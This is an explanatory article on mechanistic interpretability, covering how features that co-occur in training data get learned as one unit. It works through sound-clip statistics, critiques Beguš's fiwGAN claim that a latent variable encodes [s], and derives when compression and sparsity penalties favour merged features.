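# How co-occurrence in training data leads a model to learn separate things as one feature

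## What it means to learn two things as one

A neural network learns from regularities in its training examples. One of the most common is co-occurrence, where two elements appear in the same example or stretch of text more often than they would by chance. A network trained on such examples can learn the two elements as one, meaning that a single internal variable or detector stands for both. The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field try to work out what the parts of a network stand for, and they can easily mislabel a part that stands for two things.

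Suppose a program is given unlabeled ten-second sound clips from the hallways of houses with dogs, in which the doorbell rings and the dog barks. The program can learn that a bark is very likely when the bell rings, but co-occurrence alone doesn't show that the bell causes the bark, because the counts would be the same if the dog barked at footsteps on the path and ignored the bell. If the dog barked at every bell and at nothing else, there would be little reason for the program to separate the two sounds. It could treat them as a single noise with two parts, which is how most people hear the clack of an old camera shutter.

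### Measuring co-occurrence

Suppose the collection holds 10,000 clips, with these invented counts:

| | Bark (B) | No bark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorbell (A) | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| No doorbell | 140 | 9,460 | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Conditional probability is the share of clips with one sound that also contain the other. Of the 400 clips with a bell (A), 360 contain a bark (B), so P(B|A) = 360/400 = 0.9. Of the 500 clips with a bark, the same 360 contain a bell, so P(A|B) = 360/500 = 0.72. The two figures differ because the dog also barks at other things, so a bell is a better sign of a bark than a bark is of a bell.

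Neither figure takes account of chance. Bells occur in 4% of clips and barks in 5%, so if the two had nothing to do with each other they would meet in 0.2% of clips, or 20. They meet in 360, which is 18 times as many. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of that ratio:

PMI = log₂ [ P(A,B) / (P(A) × P(B)) ] = log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits

A score of zero means the two elements are independent, and a negative score means they occur together less often than chance predicts. The measure overrates rare pairs. Two sounds that each occur once in the collection, in the same clip, would score 13.3 bits from that single coincidence. The measure also describes only one cell of the table, the clips with both sounds. Averaging the scores of all four cells, weighted by how often each occurs, gives plain mutual information, which here is only about 0.16 bits because most clips contain neither sound.

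Correlation also uses all four cells. It is the excess of joint occurrence over chance, 0.036 − 0.002 = 0.034, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, about 0.0427. The result is about 0.80, where 1 would mean that neither the bell nor the bark ever occurs without the other.

All these numbers depend on what counts as one example. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) join 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of text into one example, so two words co-occur if both appear anywhere in it. If the examples were shorter, many of those pairs would no longer co-occur.

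Only the two smallest cells, the 40 clips with a bell alone and the 140 with a bark alone, show a learner that the two sounds are separate. The other 9,820 clips fit one sound as well as two if the learner goes only by presence and absence. Loudness could also help if bell and bark varied in strength independently. The 180 clips make up 1.8% of the collection, but a third of the 540 clips that contain either sound.

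The same cells matter to anyone who inspects the learner afterwards. Suppose a detector fires on any clip with a bell, a bark or both. An analyst who takes it for a bark detector and checks it against the whole collection will find it right on 9,960 of 10,000 clips. Only the 40 clips with a bell and no bark show that the label is wrong.

### Variables, directions and sparse autoencoders

A generative model turns input numbers, called latent variables, into outputs such as sounds or images. The speech generator in *CiwGAN and fiwGAN* (Beguš, 2020) turns 100 latent variables, three binary and 97 random values between −1 and 1, into about a second of audio. Beguš argues that training tied one of the binary variables to the sound [s].

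A feature is a property of the input or output that a model represents, such as the presence of a bark. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to write a definition that counts "cat" and "car" as features but "cat plus car" as a mixture. They considered any function of the input, but that would include the mixture. They also considered any property that people can understand, but that would exclude properties nobody has thought of yet. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. By that standard, the bell and the bark are two features if a large enough network would give each its own neuron, even if a small network learns them as one.

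Inside a network, each layer passes on a list of numbers, its activations. One can picture the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. On the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in this space, and the activations are a weighted sum of directions:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here f₁ is the strength of feature 1 in the current input and w₁ is its direction. A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more features than that, which is called superposition, some directions have to overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of others.

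The smallest case has two features in one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the code h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. A positive value means feature 1, a negative value means feature 2, and zero means neither. The code fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If the features are independent and each occurs in 5% of inputs, this happens in 0.25% of inputs. The code would work badly for the bell and the bark, which would cancel in 360 clips and be read as absent. Whether two features can share a dimension in this way therefore depends on how often they occur together.

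Two features can overlap without being merged, so directions that lie close together are a reason to look for a merger but don't prove one. Shi and colleagues use a definition from Prieto and colleagues, under which features are superposed only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Prieto and colleagues also describe a regime in which the directions of correlated features lean towards each other, so that the word "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas", but a simple linear decoder can still recover each.

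In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, so analysts have to estimate them. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Each entry in the list is an SAE latent. It has an encoder, which decides whether the latent is active and how strongly, and a decoder direction, which the latent adds to the sum when it is active. Despite the name, an SAE latent is a different thing from the latent variable of a generator: the variable is an input that an experimenter can set, while the SAE latent is a reading computed from a network's activations. In the basic version that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) set out in *Position*, training minimises

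L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x is the list of activations, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and z holds the values of the latents. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' sizes, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input; λ sets how much the penalty counts against the error. Some SAEs do without the penalty and simply keep the K largest latents. Neither method rewards the SAE for finding the directions that the network itself uses. A low loss means that the SAE has rebuilt the activations cheaply, and as Shi and colleagues point out, more than one set of directions can do that.

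### One unit, two elements

A merged unit is one variable, direction or detector that stands for two or more elements that can occur apart. Features are separable when the model can detect or produce one without the other. The definition of a merged unit covers several kinds of unit because researchers use "feature" for several kinds of object. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and components of circuits among them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes "feature" as vehicle, the part of the network that carries the content, from "feature" as content, what the vehicle stands for. In those terms, a merged unit is one vehicle with two or more contents.

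What it means for a model to learn two things as one depends on which part of the model represents them. If one latent variable controls both a bell and a bark, turning it up makes the generator produce the two sounds together. The generator might still be able to produce a bark alone using a different variable, and Beguš's generator has 99 others.

The loss is more serious if one direction carries both elements. Elhage and colleagues report that when a network has room for only one direction to represent two correlated features a and b, it keeps their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and drops (a − b)/√2. This preserves how much of the pair is present but not which of the two it was. If a layer drops the difference and the information takes no other route around that layer, nothing later in the network can distinguish a lone bell from a lone bark of the same strength.

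A detector that fires for both elements is much weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues show why with an example of two features and two neurons, where a neuron is a single entry in the list of activations. At first, each neuron responds to one feature. If the two feature directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original readings exactly. Shared responses can also be an accident of training. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training left them there, although the layer had room to give each feature its own dimension. Finding a neuron that responds to both bells and barks is therefore not enough to show that the two share a merged direction.

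### Where the association lies

The association between two elements can exist in the data, in the model, or in the tool an analyst uses to read the model.

Two things are correlated in the data whenever they appear together more or less often than chance predicts, even before a model is trained. This correlation alone can make it look as though a model has merged them. If bells and barks occur together in 360 of 10,000 audio clips and have a correlation of 0.80, a network with a perfect, entirely separate detector for each sound will show the same pattern. The two detectors will fire together 360 times, and their activity will correlate at 0.80. A high correlation between two units therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether the model has tied them together.

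The association is in the model if the network treats the two elements as one even when an input contains only one of them. For example, the bark variable may also bring in a bell, or a bell alone and a bark alone may produce the same pattern of activations. If the network keeps the elements separate but the analyst's method doesn't, the association is in the tool. This can happen when an SAE has too few latents and mixes part of one feature into the latent for another feature correlated with it, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. It can also happen through absorption, where a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place.

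Whether a merged latent is a mistake depends on what the SAE was supposed to find. A latent for bell-plus-bark is wrong if the aim is to recover the sounds in the clips, but correct if the aim is to describe the network and the network has itself merged the two. Shi and colleagues make this point in general terms and add that the SAE's reconstruction cannot show whether a latent is correct, which takes separate evidence about the model. They grade such evidence on six levels. Showing that some decoder can read a bark from the activations belongs near the bottom, while changing the feature inside the network and seeing the behaviour change as predicted belongs near the top. The second test is better evidence of what the network does with the two sounds.

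Claims that a network shows "genuine feature learning" are also hard to interpret, because the phrase conflates two distinctions. The first is whether the model now represents the elements as one merged feature or as separable features. The second is whether training produced this structure or it was already present in the statistics of the input.

A network can have separable features, or respond similarly to two sounds, without having learned anything. Before training, a network with random weights scrambles its input without necessarily destroying the information in it, so a bell and a bark may still leave different traces that an analyst can tell apart. The same network will on average respond to the bell clips much as it responds to the bark clips, because 360 of them are the same clips. This similarity looks like a learned association but comes entirely from the overlap in the table.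 Training can give each sound its own direction or combine both into one.

Clips that contain only one of the two sounds test whether a network has merged them. To tell whether training produced the merger, an analyst also needs to run the same clips through an untrained or randomised network and take the same measurement as a baseline.

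## A speech generator that tied one variable to a recurring sound

Beguš, a linguist at Berkeley, built a speech generator to study how a learner might pick up words from raw sound without labels. The generator is small enough to check by ear. It has to produce eight words using three binary variables to distinguish them, and its training recordings are fully transcribed. The variable he linked to [s] is on in the codes for "ask", "greasy" and "suit", but also in the code for "dark", which has no [s].

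### Three networks and one objective

The system is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator produces each clip as a list of 16,384 numbers. The discriminator scores real recordings and generated clips on how real they seem. It is trained to widen the gap between the two sets of scores, and the generator is trained to narrow it.

Beguš added a third network, the Q-network, following an earlier design called InfoGAN. The Q-network receives only generated clips. It has to recover the code, meaning the settings of the generator's binary variables, from the audio alone. It doesn't have to recover the generator's other inputs, which are random numbers.

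The two models tested, ciwGAN (Categorical InfoWaveGAN) and fiwGAN (Featural InfoWaveGAN), use different kinds of code. In ciwGAN, exactly one variable is on at a time, so five words need five variables. In fiwGAN, any combination can be on, so three variables give 2³ = 8 codes. Different words can share an "on" variable only in fiwGAN, so only fiwGAN can learn to use one variable for a sound that several words have in common.

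Beguš and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, write the objective in a form equivalent to this:

min over G, Q; max over D:  E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z,c))] − λ E[log Q(c | G(z,c))]

Here x is a recording, c is the code, z is the random numbers, and G(z,c) is the clip the generator makes from z and c. D is the discriminator's score, and Q(c | G(z,c)) is the probability the Q-network assigns to the code the generator used. In the first two terms, the generator and discriminator compete over realism. The last term rewards both the generator and the Q-network when the code can be read from the clip, and λ sets the weight of this reward. The formula omits a penalty that keeps the discriminator's scores from changing too sharply.

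Suppose each of the three variables is equally likely to be on or off. A Q-network that can only guess gives the right code a probability of 1/8, so its loss is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits per clip, one bit for each variable. The first variable's share of the loss would stay at one bit if it had no effect on the audio, but would fall almost to zero if it switched a hiss on and off, because a hiss is easy to detect. The last term therefore favours codes that mark audible differences. The discriminator penalises clips that don't resemble the recordings, which are all single words, so the easiest audible difference for a code to mark is which word the clip contains.

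The objective doesn't require any one variable to represent one sound. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to pair eight words with eight codes, and a Q-network that can recognise all eight words can recover the code under any of them. Giving the words with [s] the same value of a variable could make the Q-network's job easier, since a single hiss detector would then determine that value. But this isn't necessary, so an analyst who finds that the [s] words share a value has to consider whether it happened by chance.

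### Eight words from two sentences

The recordings come from TIMIT, a corpus of American English that Texas Instruments, MIT and SRI designed for speech recognition research. *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993) documents the corpus, in which 630 speakers each read ten sentences. Two of the sentences were the same for every speaker, because the designers wanted to compare dialects. One was "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". The other, about not wanting to carry an oily rag, contains the words "ask", "carry" and "like".

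Beguš chose eight content words with at least 630 recordings each: "ask", "carry", "dark", "greasy", "like", "suit", "water" and "year". They are so common in the corpus because all eight occur in those two sentences. If each speaker contributes one "dark" from the shared sentence, that sentence supplies 630 of the word's 644 recordings (97.8%), and "suit" follows "dark" in all 630. The two sentences supply 8 × 630 = 5,040 of the 5,165 recordings in the training set. Garofolo and colleagues advise against training on these sentences, partly because their words would be over-represented and might skew a model.

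The generator never had a training example containing "dark suit", because the recordings had been cut into single words, but some recordings of "dark" still had a trace of the [s] from "suit". Beguš found [s]-like noise in about 27% of the first 100 recordings of "dark", during the puff of air that follows the [k]. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way. He attributes the noise to the influence of the next word.

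The transcriptions show how this could happen. *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*, a short description of the corpus from the US standards institute NIST, includes a sample sentence in which "dark" ends and the [s] of "suit" begins at sample 23,360. The release of the [k] takes up the 39 milliseconds before that point. A speaker who starts to shape the [s] during the release leaves some hiss in the "dark" clip. A word boundary set slightly late would have the same effect.

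The words "ask", "greasy" and "suit" contain an [s] (some speakers say "greasy" with a [z], which Beguš counts as [s]-like). The recordings of "dark" also end with [s] noise, but only because the corpus designers happened to write "dark suit" in one sentence. If they had written "dark coat" instead, there would have been no [s] to spill over.

"Dark" and [s]-like noise co-occur less often than chance would predict. The noise is in 27% of the recordings of "dark" but about 40% of the whole training set, assuming it is in all 1,893 recordings of "ask", "greasy" and "suit" and a few of "year". The association appears only when "dark" is compared with the other words that have no [s]. Beguš mentions four recordings of "year", out of 650, that begin with a "sh" sound, and reports nothing similar for "carry", "like" or "water". So if a fourth word had to share a variable setting with the three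 [s] words, "dark" was the best fit on sound.

### What came out of each code

After 20,026 training steps, Beguš generated 100 clips for each of the eight codes, setting "on" variables to 2 instead of the 1 used in training. He used transcriptions of the clips to match each code to a word. Six words had a clear code of their own, with success rates from 46% to 61%. "Water" and "like" were harder to match to a code.

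| Code | Word | Clips with that word | Clips with an [s]-like sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 0, 0] | greasy | 47 | at least 66 |
| [2, 0, 2] | suit | 46 | at least 46 |
| [2, 2, 0] | ask | 61 | at least 83 |
| [2, 2, 2] | dark | 54 | 35 |
| [0, 0, 0] | like (tentative) | 17 | 43 |
| [0, 0, 2] | carry | 47 | 41 |
| [0, 2, 0] | water | 32 | 1 |
| [0, 2, 2] | year | 50 | 0 |

The "at least" figures count the clips heard as "ask", "greasy" or "suit", so the true numbers may be higher. The other five figures are Beguš's counts of clips whose transcription has an s, z or f. At least 230 of 400 clips have an [s]-like sound with the first variable on, compared with 85 of 400 with it off.

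To test the pattern, Beguš fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each variable changes the odds that a clip contains an [s]-like sound. All three variables had a significant effect, and the first had the largest. But the regression would give much the same result even if the first variable did not represent [s] itself. Once the codes for "ask", "greasy" and "suit" all have the variable on, for whatever reason, turning it on will produce more [s].

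The recordings make it hard to separate the two explanations. In seven of the eight words, the [s] is present in nearly every recording or in almost none. "Dark" is the only word in which the noise comes and goes while the rest of the word stays the same. This is also why the code for "dark" is the most important evidence, since it has the first variable on but its word has no [s]. Thirty-five of its 100 clips have an [s]-like sound, compared with 1 for "water" and 0 for "year".

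The other two codes with the variable off weaken that evidence, because they produced 43 and 41 [s]-like clips. Beguš explains the 43 by noting that [0, 0, 0] has no clear word of its own. For the other code, he cites the recordings of "year" that begin with "sh". His counts don't fit this explanation, because the code for "year" produced no [s]-like clips and the 41 belong to the code for "carry". Of those 41 clips, 23 were the word "suit".

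The regression also treated each variable's effect as separate from the others, which the table suggests is wrong. When the first variable is off, turning the second on reduces the number of [s]-like clips from 84 in 200 to one in 200.

### Invented words

Beguš gives more weight to what the [s]-like clips contained. With the first variable off, most were words from the training set. At the code for "dark", 19 of the 35 were "suit", but some of the others were words that were not in the training set, including "start" and "sart". None of the eight training words contains the sequence [st]. He reads these clips as "dark" with an [s] added, and takes them as a sign that the first variable represents the presence of [s].

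They could also be blends of "dark" and "suit", whose codes differ only in the second variable. The ciwGAN experiments show that blends can arise without any shared variable. In the first, Beguš trained on "oily", "rag", "suit", "water" and "year", with one variable for each word. The codes for "suit" and "year" both sometimes produced "sear". The likely source is the four recordings of "year" that start with "sh", but the noise in the generated clip is higher in frequency, like the [s] of "suit". The network seems to have joined the start of "suit" to the rest of "year".

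The code for "water" produced about 15 clips of "watery", which joins "water" to the last vowel of "oily", though nothing in the training recordings would explain it. Beguš then trained the same network further, from 8,011 to 19,244 steps. Given the same inputs, it now produced "water" or "oily" in place of some of the "watery" clips. An invented word can therefore be an error that disappears with more training, and doesn't show by itself that two sounds occurred together in the data. The network also invented words based on "dark" and "year". About 27% of the "dark" recordings had some [s]-like noise, but only 0.6% of the "year" recordings had a "sh".

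A second ciwGAN, trained on ten words, is a more direct comparison because it used the same 644 recordings of "dark". Its code for "dark" produced 49 clips of "dark", 21 of "rag" and none of "suit", "ask" or "greasy". The code for "suit" produced 92 clips of "suit" and none of "dark". Another 29 clips from the code for "dark" matched no word, and some may have had an [s]. Even so, the noisy recordings alone did not make the network mix up "dark" and "suit"; the mix-up appeared when the two words had to share variables.

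Most of fiwGAN's mistakes were between words with similar codes. In the table of raw counts, 255 clips contained a word that Beguš assigns to a different code from the one used to generate the clip. In 219 of them (86%), the two codes differed in only one variable. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the other seven codes, that share would be 43%, because three of the seven differ in only one variable. (This calculation accepts his tentative placing of "like" at [0, 0, 0].) For example, the codes for "carry" and "suit" differ only in the first variable, and the network often produced one word for the other, although the words differ in much more than an [s].

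This could explain many of the [s]-like clips even if no variable stands for [s]. The code for "dark" is next to the codes for "suit" and "ask", the code for "carry" is next to the one for "suit", and [0, 0, 0] is next to the one for "greasy". The code for "year" isn't next to the code for any word containing [s], and it produced no [s]. "Water" fits less well, because its code is next to the one for "ask" but produced only one [s]-like clip.

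### Pushing the variables out of range

Beguš (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, introduced the method of setting a latent variable far beyond its training values to find out what it does. He had trained a plain GAN on the beginnings of words like "pit" and "spit", and he used regression to find the latent variables that went with [s]. When he raised and lowered them, the [s] appeared and disappeared, and its noise grew louder or softer with the value. According to Beguš and Zhou, that training set had 4,930 syllables without an [s] and 533 with one, so the network could learn what an [s] adds to otherwise similar syllables. The eight words in the fiwGAN experiment include no such pairs.

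In fiwGAN, Beguš raised the "on" values from 2 to 5 and then to 15. At 2, the right word came out about half the time. At 15, the codes for "ask", "carry", "water" and "dark" each produced the right word in 100 clips out of 100, and the code for "greasy" did so in 93. The clips for each code were also nearly identical, although the 97 random inputs were different every time, because high code values overwhelm the other inputs. Beguš takes this to reveal each code's underlying word, and it does support the way he matched codes to words.

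The method has limits. The code [0, 0, 0] has no positive value to raise. The code for "year" produced both "year" and "like" at 5, and at 15 it produced a sound that was hard to identify, probably a blend of the two. When Beguš later trained a larger fiwGAN on the whole of TIMIT, values far outside the training range produced unintelligible audio. Training does not constrain what the network does at 15, so it may behave differently there than at 1.

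The results are also some evidence against the idea that the first variable adds an [s]. With all three variables at 2, 35 clips had an [s]-like sound. At 5, Beguš heard 93 clips as "dark" and 7 as something like "sark". At 15, he heard all 100 as "dark". If the first variable added an [s], raising it should have produced more clips with an [s], but there were fewer. However, the other two variables also went up and may have overridden it, and a clip heard as "dark" could still have a little hiss after the [k], as in the recordings. Raising only the first variable to 15 gave 93 clips of "greasy" and 6 of "ask", all with an [s]-like sound. This fits the idea, but that setting is the code for "greasy", so we would expect an [s] even if the variable didn't add one.

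### The odds of the grouping

Beguš worked out how likely it is that four words with [s]-like noise would share a variable setting by accident. One can picture the eight codes as the corners of a cube, with each variable as one dimension. A variable setting, such as "first variable on", is then a face of the cube with four corners. There are 70 ways to choose four corners out of eight, and six of them form a face:

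6/70 ≈ 8.6%

This calculation treats "dark" as an [s] word from the start. Only three of the words really contain an [s]. There are 56 ways to choose their corners, and 24 of these put all three on one face. That is a 43% chance, so it is hardly surprising that "ask", "greasy" and "suit" share a setting. The rest of the evidence is that "dark" took the fourth corner of that face, which had a one-in-five chance because five words remained. Multiplying 43% by 1/5 gives 8.6% again.

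If "year" had been in that corner, its four "sh" recordings could have explained the result instead, much as Beguš uses them to explain [s]-like clips elsewhere. Counting either word as a success doubles the chance to 17%.

The calculation also assumes that [s] was the only property anyone would have noticed. Four of the eight words contain a [k] ("ask", "carry", "dark" and "like"), and four end in a [t] or [k] ("ask", "dark", "like" and "suit"). Neither group lines up with a variable in this network, but if one had, it would have looked just as meaningful. Suppose there were five such properties, each shared by four words and independent of the others. The chance that at least one would line up with a variable is

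1 − (64/70)⁵ ≈ 36%

Real properties overlap, as these two do in three words, so this is only a rough guide. It still shows that 8.6% is too low if the property was chosen after seeing the results. Beguš says the pattern could be due to chance and needs further work. He analysed only one trained fiwGAN on these eight words. Retraining it from different random starting weights would help, since chance alone would produce the grouping in about one run in twelve.

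### Sounds spread over several variables

The fiwGAN trained on all of TIMIT had 13 binary variables for 6,229 different words. Beguš listened to the outputs of 70 of the 8,192 possible codes, and 29 of the 70 mostly produced one recognisable word. Six of the codes often produced outputs that began with [k]. All six had variables 5, 6 and 7 on and variable 12 off, and he could not reliably identify an initial [k] in the outputs of the other 64. So in this model the sound went with a combination of four variables rather than one.

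This result needs even more caution than the [s] result. There are 11,440 ways to fix four of 13 binary variables, so someone who looks through the outputs has many possible patterns to find. Trying new codes would test the pattern. It covers 512 codes, and Beguš notes that he has not tested all of them.

Chen and Elsner (2023), in *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, tested the claim that each variable controls roughly one feature. They trained ciwGAN on English and French syllables and looked at nasality, the quality a vowel or consonant has when air flows through the nose. For English, they used TIMIT but left out the two sentences that every speaker read, to avoid the kind of bias that affected "dark".

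English and French make a good comparison because they differ in whether nasal vowels occur without a nasal consonant after them. English vowels are nasal only before a nasal consonant, as in "pan", so a learner never encounters a nasal vowel on its own. In French, a vowel can be nasal with no nasal consonant after it, as in "bon". In the French training set, 1,031 syllables had a nasal vowel before an ordinary stop consonant and only 47 had one before a nasal consonant. About 4% of nasal vowels came before a nasal consonant, compared with 23% of all vowels.

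In the English network, seven latent variables correlated strongly with nasal consonants, but only two had a strong effect when Chen and Elsner varied them between −5 and 5. They found no variable that regularly controlled vowel nasality. Even the two variables that correlated best with nasal vowels mainly changed the consonant. Every clip with a nasal vowel also had a nasal consonant, as one would expect if the network had learned nasal vowels and nasal consonants as one feature. The French network encoded nasality differently. In general, several variables acted together on a feature, which is evidence against a one-to-one match between variables and features.

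Some of the English result could come from the method used to detect nasal sounds. Chen and Elsner used a neural network to detect them in the generated clips. TIMIT has no labels for nasal vowels, so the English detector learned nasality from consonants, and a vowel counted as nasal if it triggered both this detector and a vowel detector. The method may have missed nasal vowels that didn't sound enough like an [n] or [m]. The French corpus had labels for both nasal consonants and nasal vowels.

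### Separating sounds from the words they came in

Another way to study these ties is to find which part of the generator holds them. Beguš and Zhou average the activations in each layer to get a curve over time, which they can compare with the final waveform. They then change one latent variable while keeping the others constant, and track where the curves change in each layer.

Šegedin (2025) tries to remove the words altogether in *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs*. In a standard generator of this kind, a fully connected layer first turns the latent variables into a grid of 1,024 channels and 16 time steps. Convolutional layers then expand the grid into audio. The fully connected layer has separate weights for each time step, so it can put sounds in the order of a particular word. The convolutional layers apply the same weights at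 every position, so they should hold what the network has learned about neighbouring sounds in general. Šegedin skips the fully connected layer and feeds the convolutional layers a random grid.

With 1,024 channels, random grids produced almost no recognisable speech, probably because a random grid of that size is unlike anything the layers received in training. When Šegedin trained generators with only 8 channels, random grids produced strings of speech-like sounds that didn't form any particular word.

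Šegedin used this to test whether a network had learned a rule about [s]. One training set had six words in which [s] never comes directly before a vowel, such as "scope" and "past". The other set replaced three of them with "bossy", "sap" and "six", in which it does. Each word had 300 synthetic recordings. He then measured the time between the end of each [s] and the start of the next vowel in the generated clips. The gap was longer in networks trained without [s] directly before a vowel, by about 21 milliseconds if the figures are in seconds. Skipping the fully connected layer made no significant difference to this.

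Šegedin concludes that the convolutional layers can hold the rule independently of the words, but his results are also consistent with a weaker conclusion. The estimated effect was about a third smaller without the fully connected layer, and the uncertainty is wide enough that most of the effect might have disappeared. He also labelled all the clips himself and trained only one network for each condition.

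The same approach could be useful for "dark". If the convolutional layers had learned that hiss often follows a [k], random grids should produce [k] followed by hiss, whatever comes before the [k]. If the hiss appeared only when the fully connected layer was in use, it would be tied to the word "dark" or its code. This would require a new network with a narrow layer, and retraining without the shared sentence would leave only 14 recordings of "dark" in TIMIT.

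## Why training objectives reward merging features that occur together

Only some of Beguš's recordings of "dark" had [s]-like noise. If they all had it, none of them could have shown that the noise wasn't part of the word. A training objective depends only on the training examples, so merging two features doesn't raise the loss if no example shows that they are separate. If some examples do, the merger raises the loss on those examples, and it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the loss on the other examples by more.

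### Features that never occur apart

Suppose the bell and the bark always occurred together, and always at the same strength f. The activations would then be

h = f·w₁ + f·w₂ = f·(w₁ + w₂)

where w₁ is the bell's direction and w₂ is the bark's. Only the sum of the two directions ever appears. If the sum is (1, 1), it could come from a bell at (1, 0) and a bark at (0, 1), from a bell at (0.5, 1) and a bark at (0.5, 0), or from a single feature at (1, 1). All three fit every clip equally well, and a million more clips from the same houses wouldn't change that. Statisticians call such quantities non-identifiable. Only information from outside the collection could separate the two sounds, such as a clip from a house with no dog, or labels that mark which part of the noise is the bark.

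If the two sounds varied in strength independently, the activations would fill a wedge between w₁ and w₂ instead of lying on a line. That would show two dimensions of variation, but it wouldn't be enough to identify w₁ and w₂, because any pair of directions whose wedge contains the data can reconstruct it exactly. The narrowest such wedge has w₁ and w₂ as its edges only if each sound is sometimes very faint while the other is loud, and a clip of a loud bell with a very faint bark is almost a clip of a bell alone.

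Clips with only one sound help to fix the directions because they make most other descriptions less sparse, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains in general terms. Suppose the original axes measure the bell and the bark separately, while axes rotated by 45 degrees measure their sum and difference. A clip with only one sound needs one non-zero number on the original axes and two on the rotated ones. A clip with both sounds at equal strength needs two on the original axes and one on the rotated ones. The opening table has 360 joint clips and 180 lone ones, so the original axes need 900 non-zero numbers and the rotated axes need 720. By this count, there are too few lone clips to single out the bell and the bark.

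### Compression

Suppose a layer has only one number in which to store the strengths of two features, x₁ and x₂. Each has variance σ², and their correlation is ρ. The layer stores

r = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ

where θ sets the mix. At 0 degrees the layer stores only x₁, and at 90 degrees only x₂. The variance of r is

σ² cos²θ + σ² sin²θ + 2ρσ² cos θ sin θ = σ²(1 + ρ sin 2θ)

For a positive ρ this is largest at 45 degrees, where the layer stores (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the variance is (1 + ρ)σ². The two features have a total variance of 2σ², so for a correlation of 0.8 the shared direction keeps

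(1 + ρ)/2 = (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90%

The missing 10% of the total variance is the variance of the difference, (x₁ − x₂)/√2. If the features were uncorrelated, every mix would keep 50% of the total variance, so mixing would bring no advantage.

The bell and the bark have slightly unequal variances, but their correlation is also about 0.80, and the best single direction for them again keeps about 90% of the variance. A direction that mixes the two equally reproduces the 360 joint clips exactly. It turns each of the 180 clips with only one sound into half a bell and half a bark, which gives a squared error of ½² + ½² = 0.5 per clip, or 90 in total. A direction for the bark alone would miss all 400 bells, for a total error of 400. Adding 0.72 of a bell whenever there is a bark would reduce that to 141. Two separate directions would reduce the error to zero.

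Compression therefore rewards merging features only when the model has little room to represent them separately. The networks in which Elhage and colleagues saw the difference between two features disappear had only one direction for both. With a little more room, features can have similar but distinct directions, as in the autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on bags of words. The same pressure affects the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that analysts use to study models. Chanin and colleagues attribute merging in narrow SAEs to the reconstruction loss.

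*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) contains a similar calculation, but there ρ is the cosine of the angle between two directions of length one. The best shared SAE latent lies halfway between them and captures 1 + ρ of their combined squared length of 2. The loss includes a group penalty, which is smaller when both directions use the same latent. The total loss is 2λ with two separate latents and (1 − ρ) + λ√(1 + ρ) with a shared one. At a cosine of 0.8, the shared latent gives the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.30, but at right angles λ would have to exceed 1. Two features can therefore merge because their directions are close as well as because they often occur together, and an analyst who finds a merged latent has to consider both explanations.

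### Sparsity

A sparsity penalty can reward merging even when there is room for both features, because it charges for every active latent. Take two features, A and B, whose directions have length one and are at right angles, and suppose each is either absent or present at strength 1. The loss on an input is

½‖error‖² + λ‖code‖₁

where the code is the list of latent values, none of which can be negative, and λ = 0.1. Researchers call an SAE's list of directions a dictionary and each direction an atom. Compare the dictionary {A, B} with {A, M}, where M = (A + B)/√2 is an atom for the pair.

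If an input of length s lies exactly along an atom, its best code is s − λ, because the last bit of accuracy costs more in penalty than it saves in error. The loss is then

½λ² + λ(s − λ) = λs − ½λ²

For A alone, s = 1 and the loss is 0.095. When both features are present, {A, B} has twice this loss, 0.19, while M has a loss of only 0.136 because it lies along their sum, which has length √2. The loss is higher when B is alone, because only 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 of B lies along M. The best code is then 0.607, and the loss is ½ − ½(0.607)² ≈ 0.316. Subtracting some of A would improve the reconstruction, but that would require a negative code.

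| Input | Loss with {A, B} | Loss with {A, M} |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| B alone | 0.095 | 0.316 |
| A and B together | 0.190 | 0.136 |

The merged dictionary saves 0.0536 on each joint input and loses 0.2207 on each lone B. It has the lower total loss once B occurs with A more than 0.2207/0.0536 ≈ 4.1 times as often as it occurs alone. How often A occurs alone makes no difference. For other values of λ the threshold is

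(0.25 − 0.293λ) / (0.586λ − 0.5λ²)

This gives 8.4 at λ = 0.05 and 2.0 at λ = 0.2, so a stronger penalty merges pairs that come apart more often.

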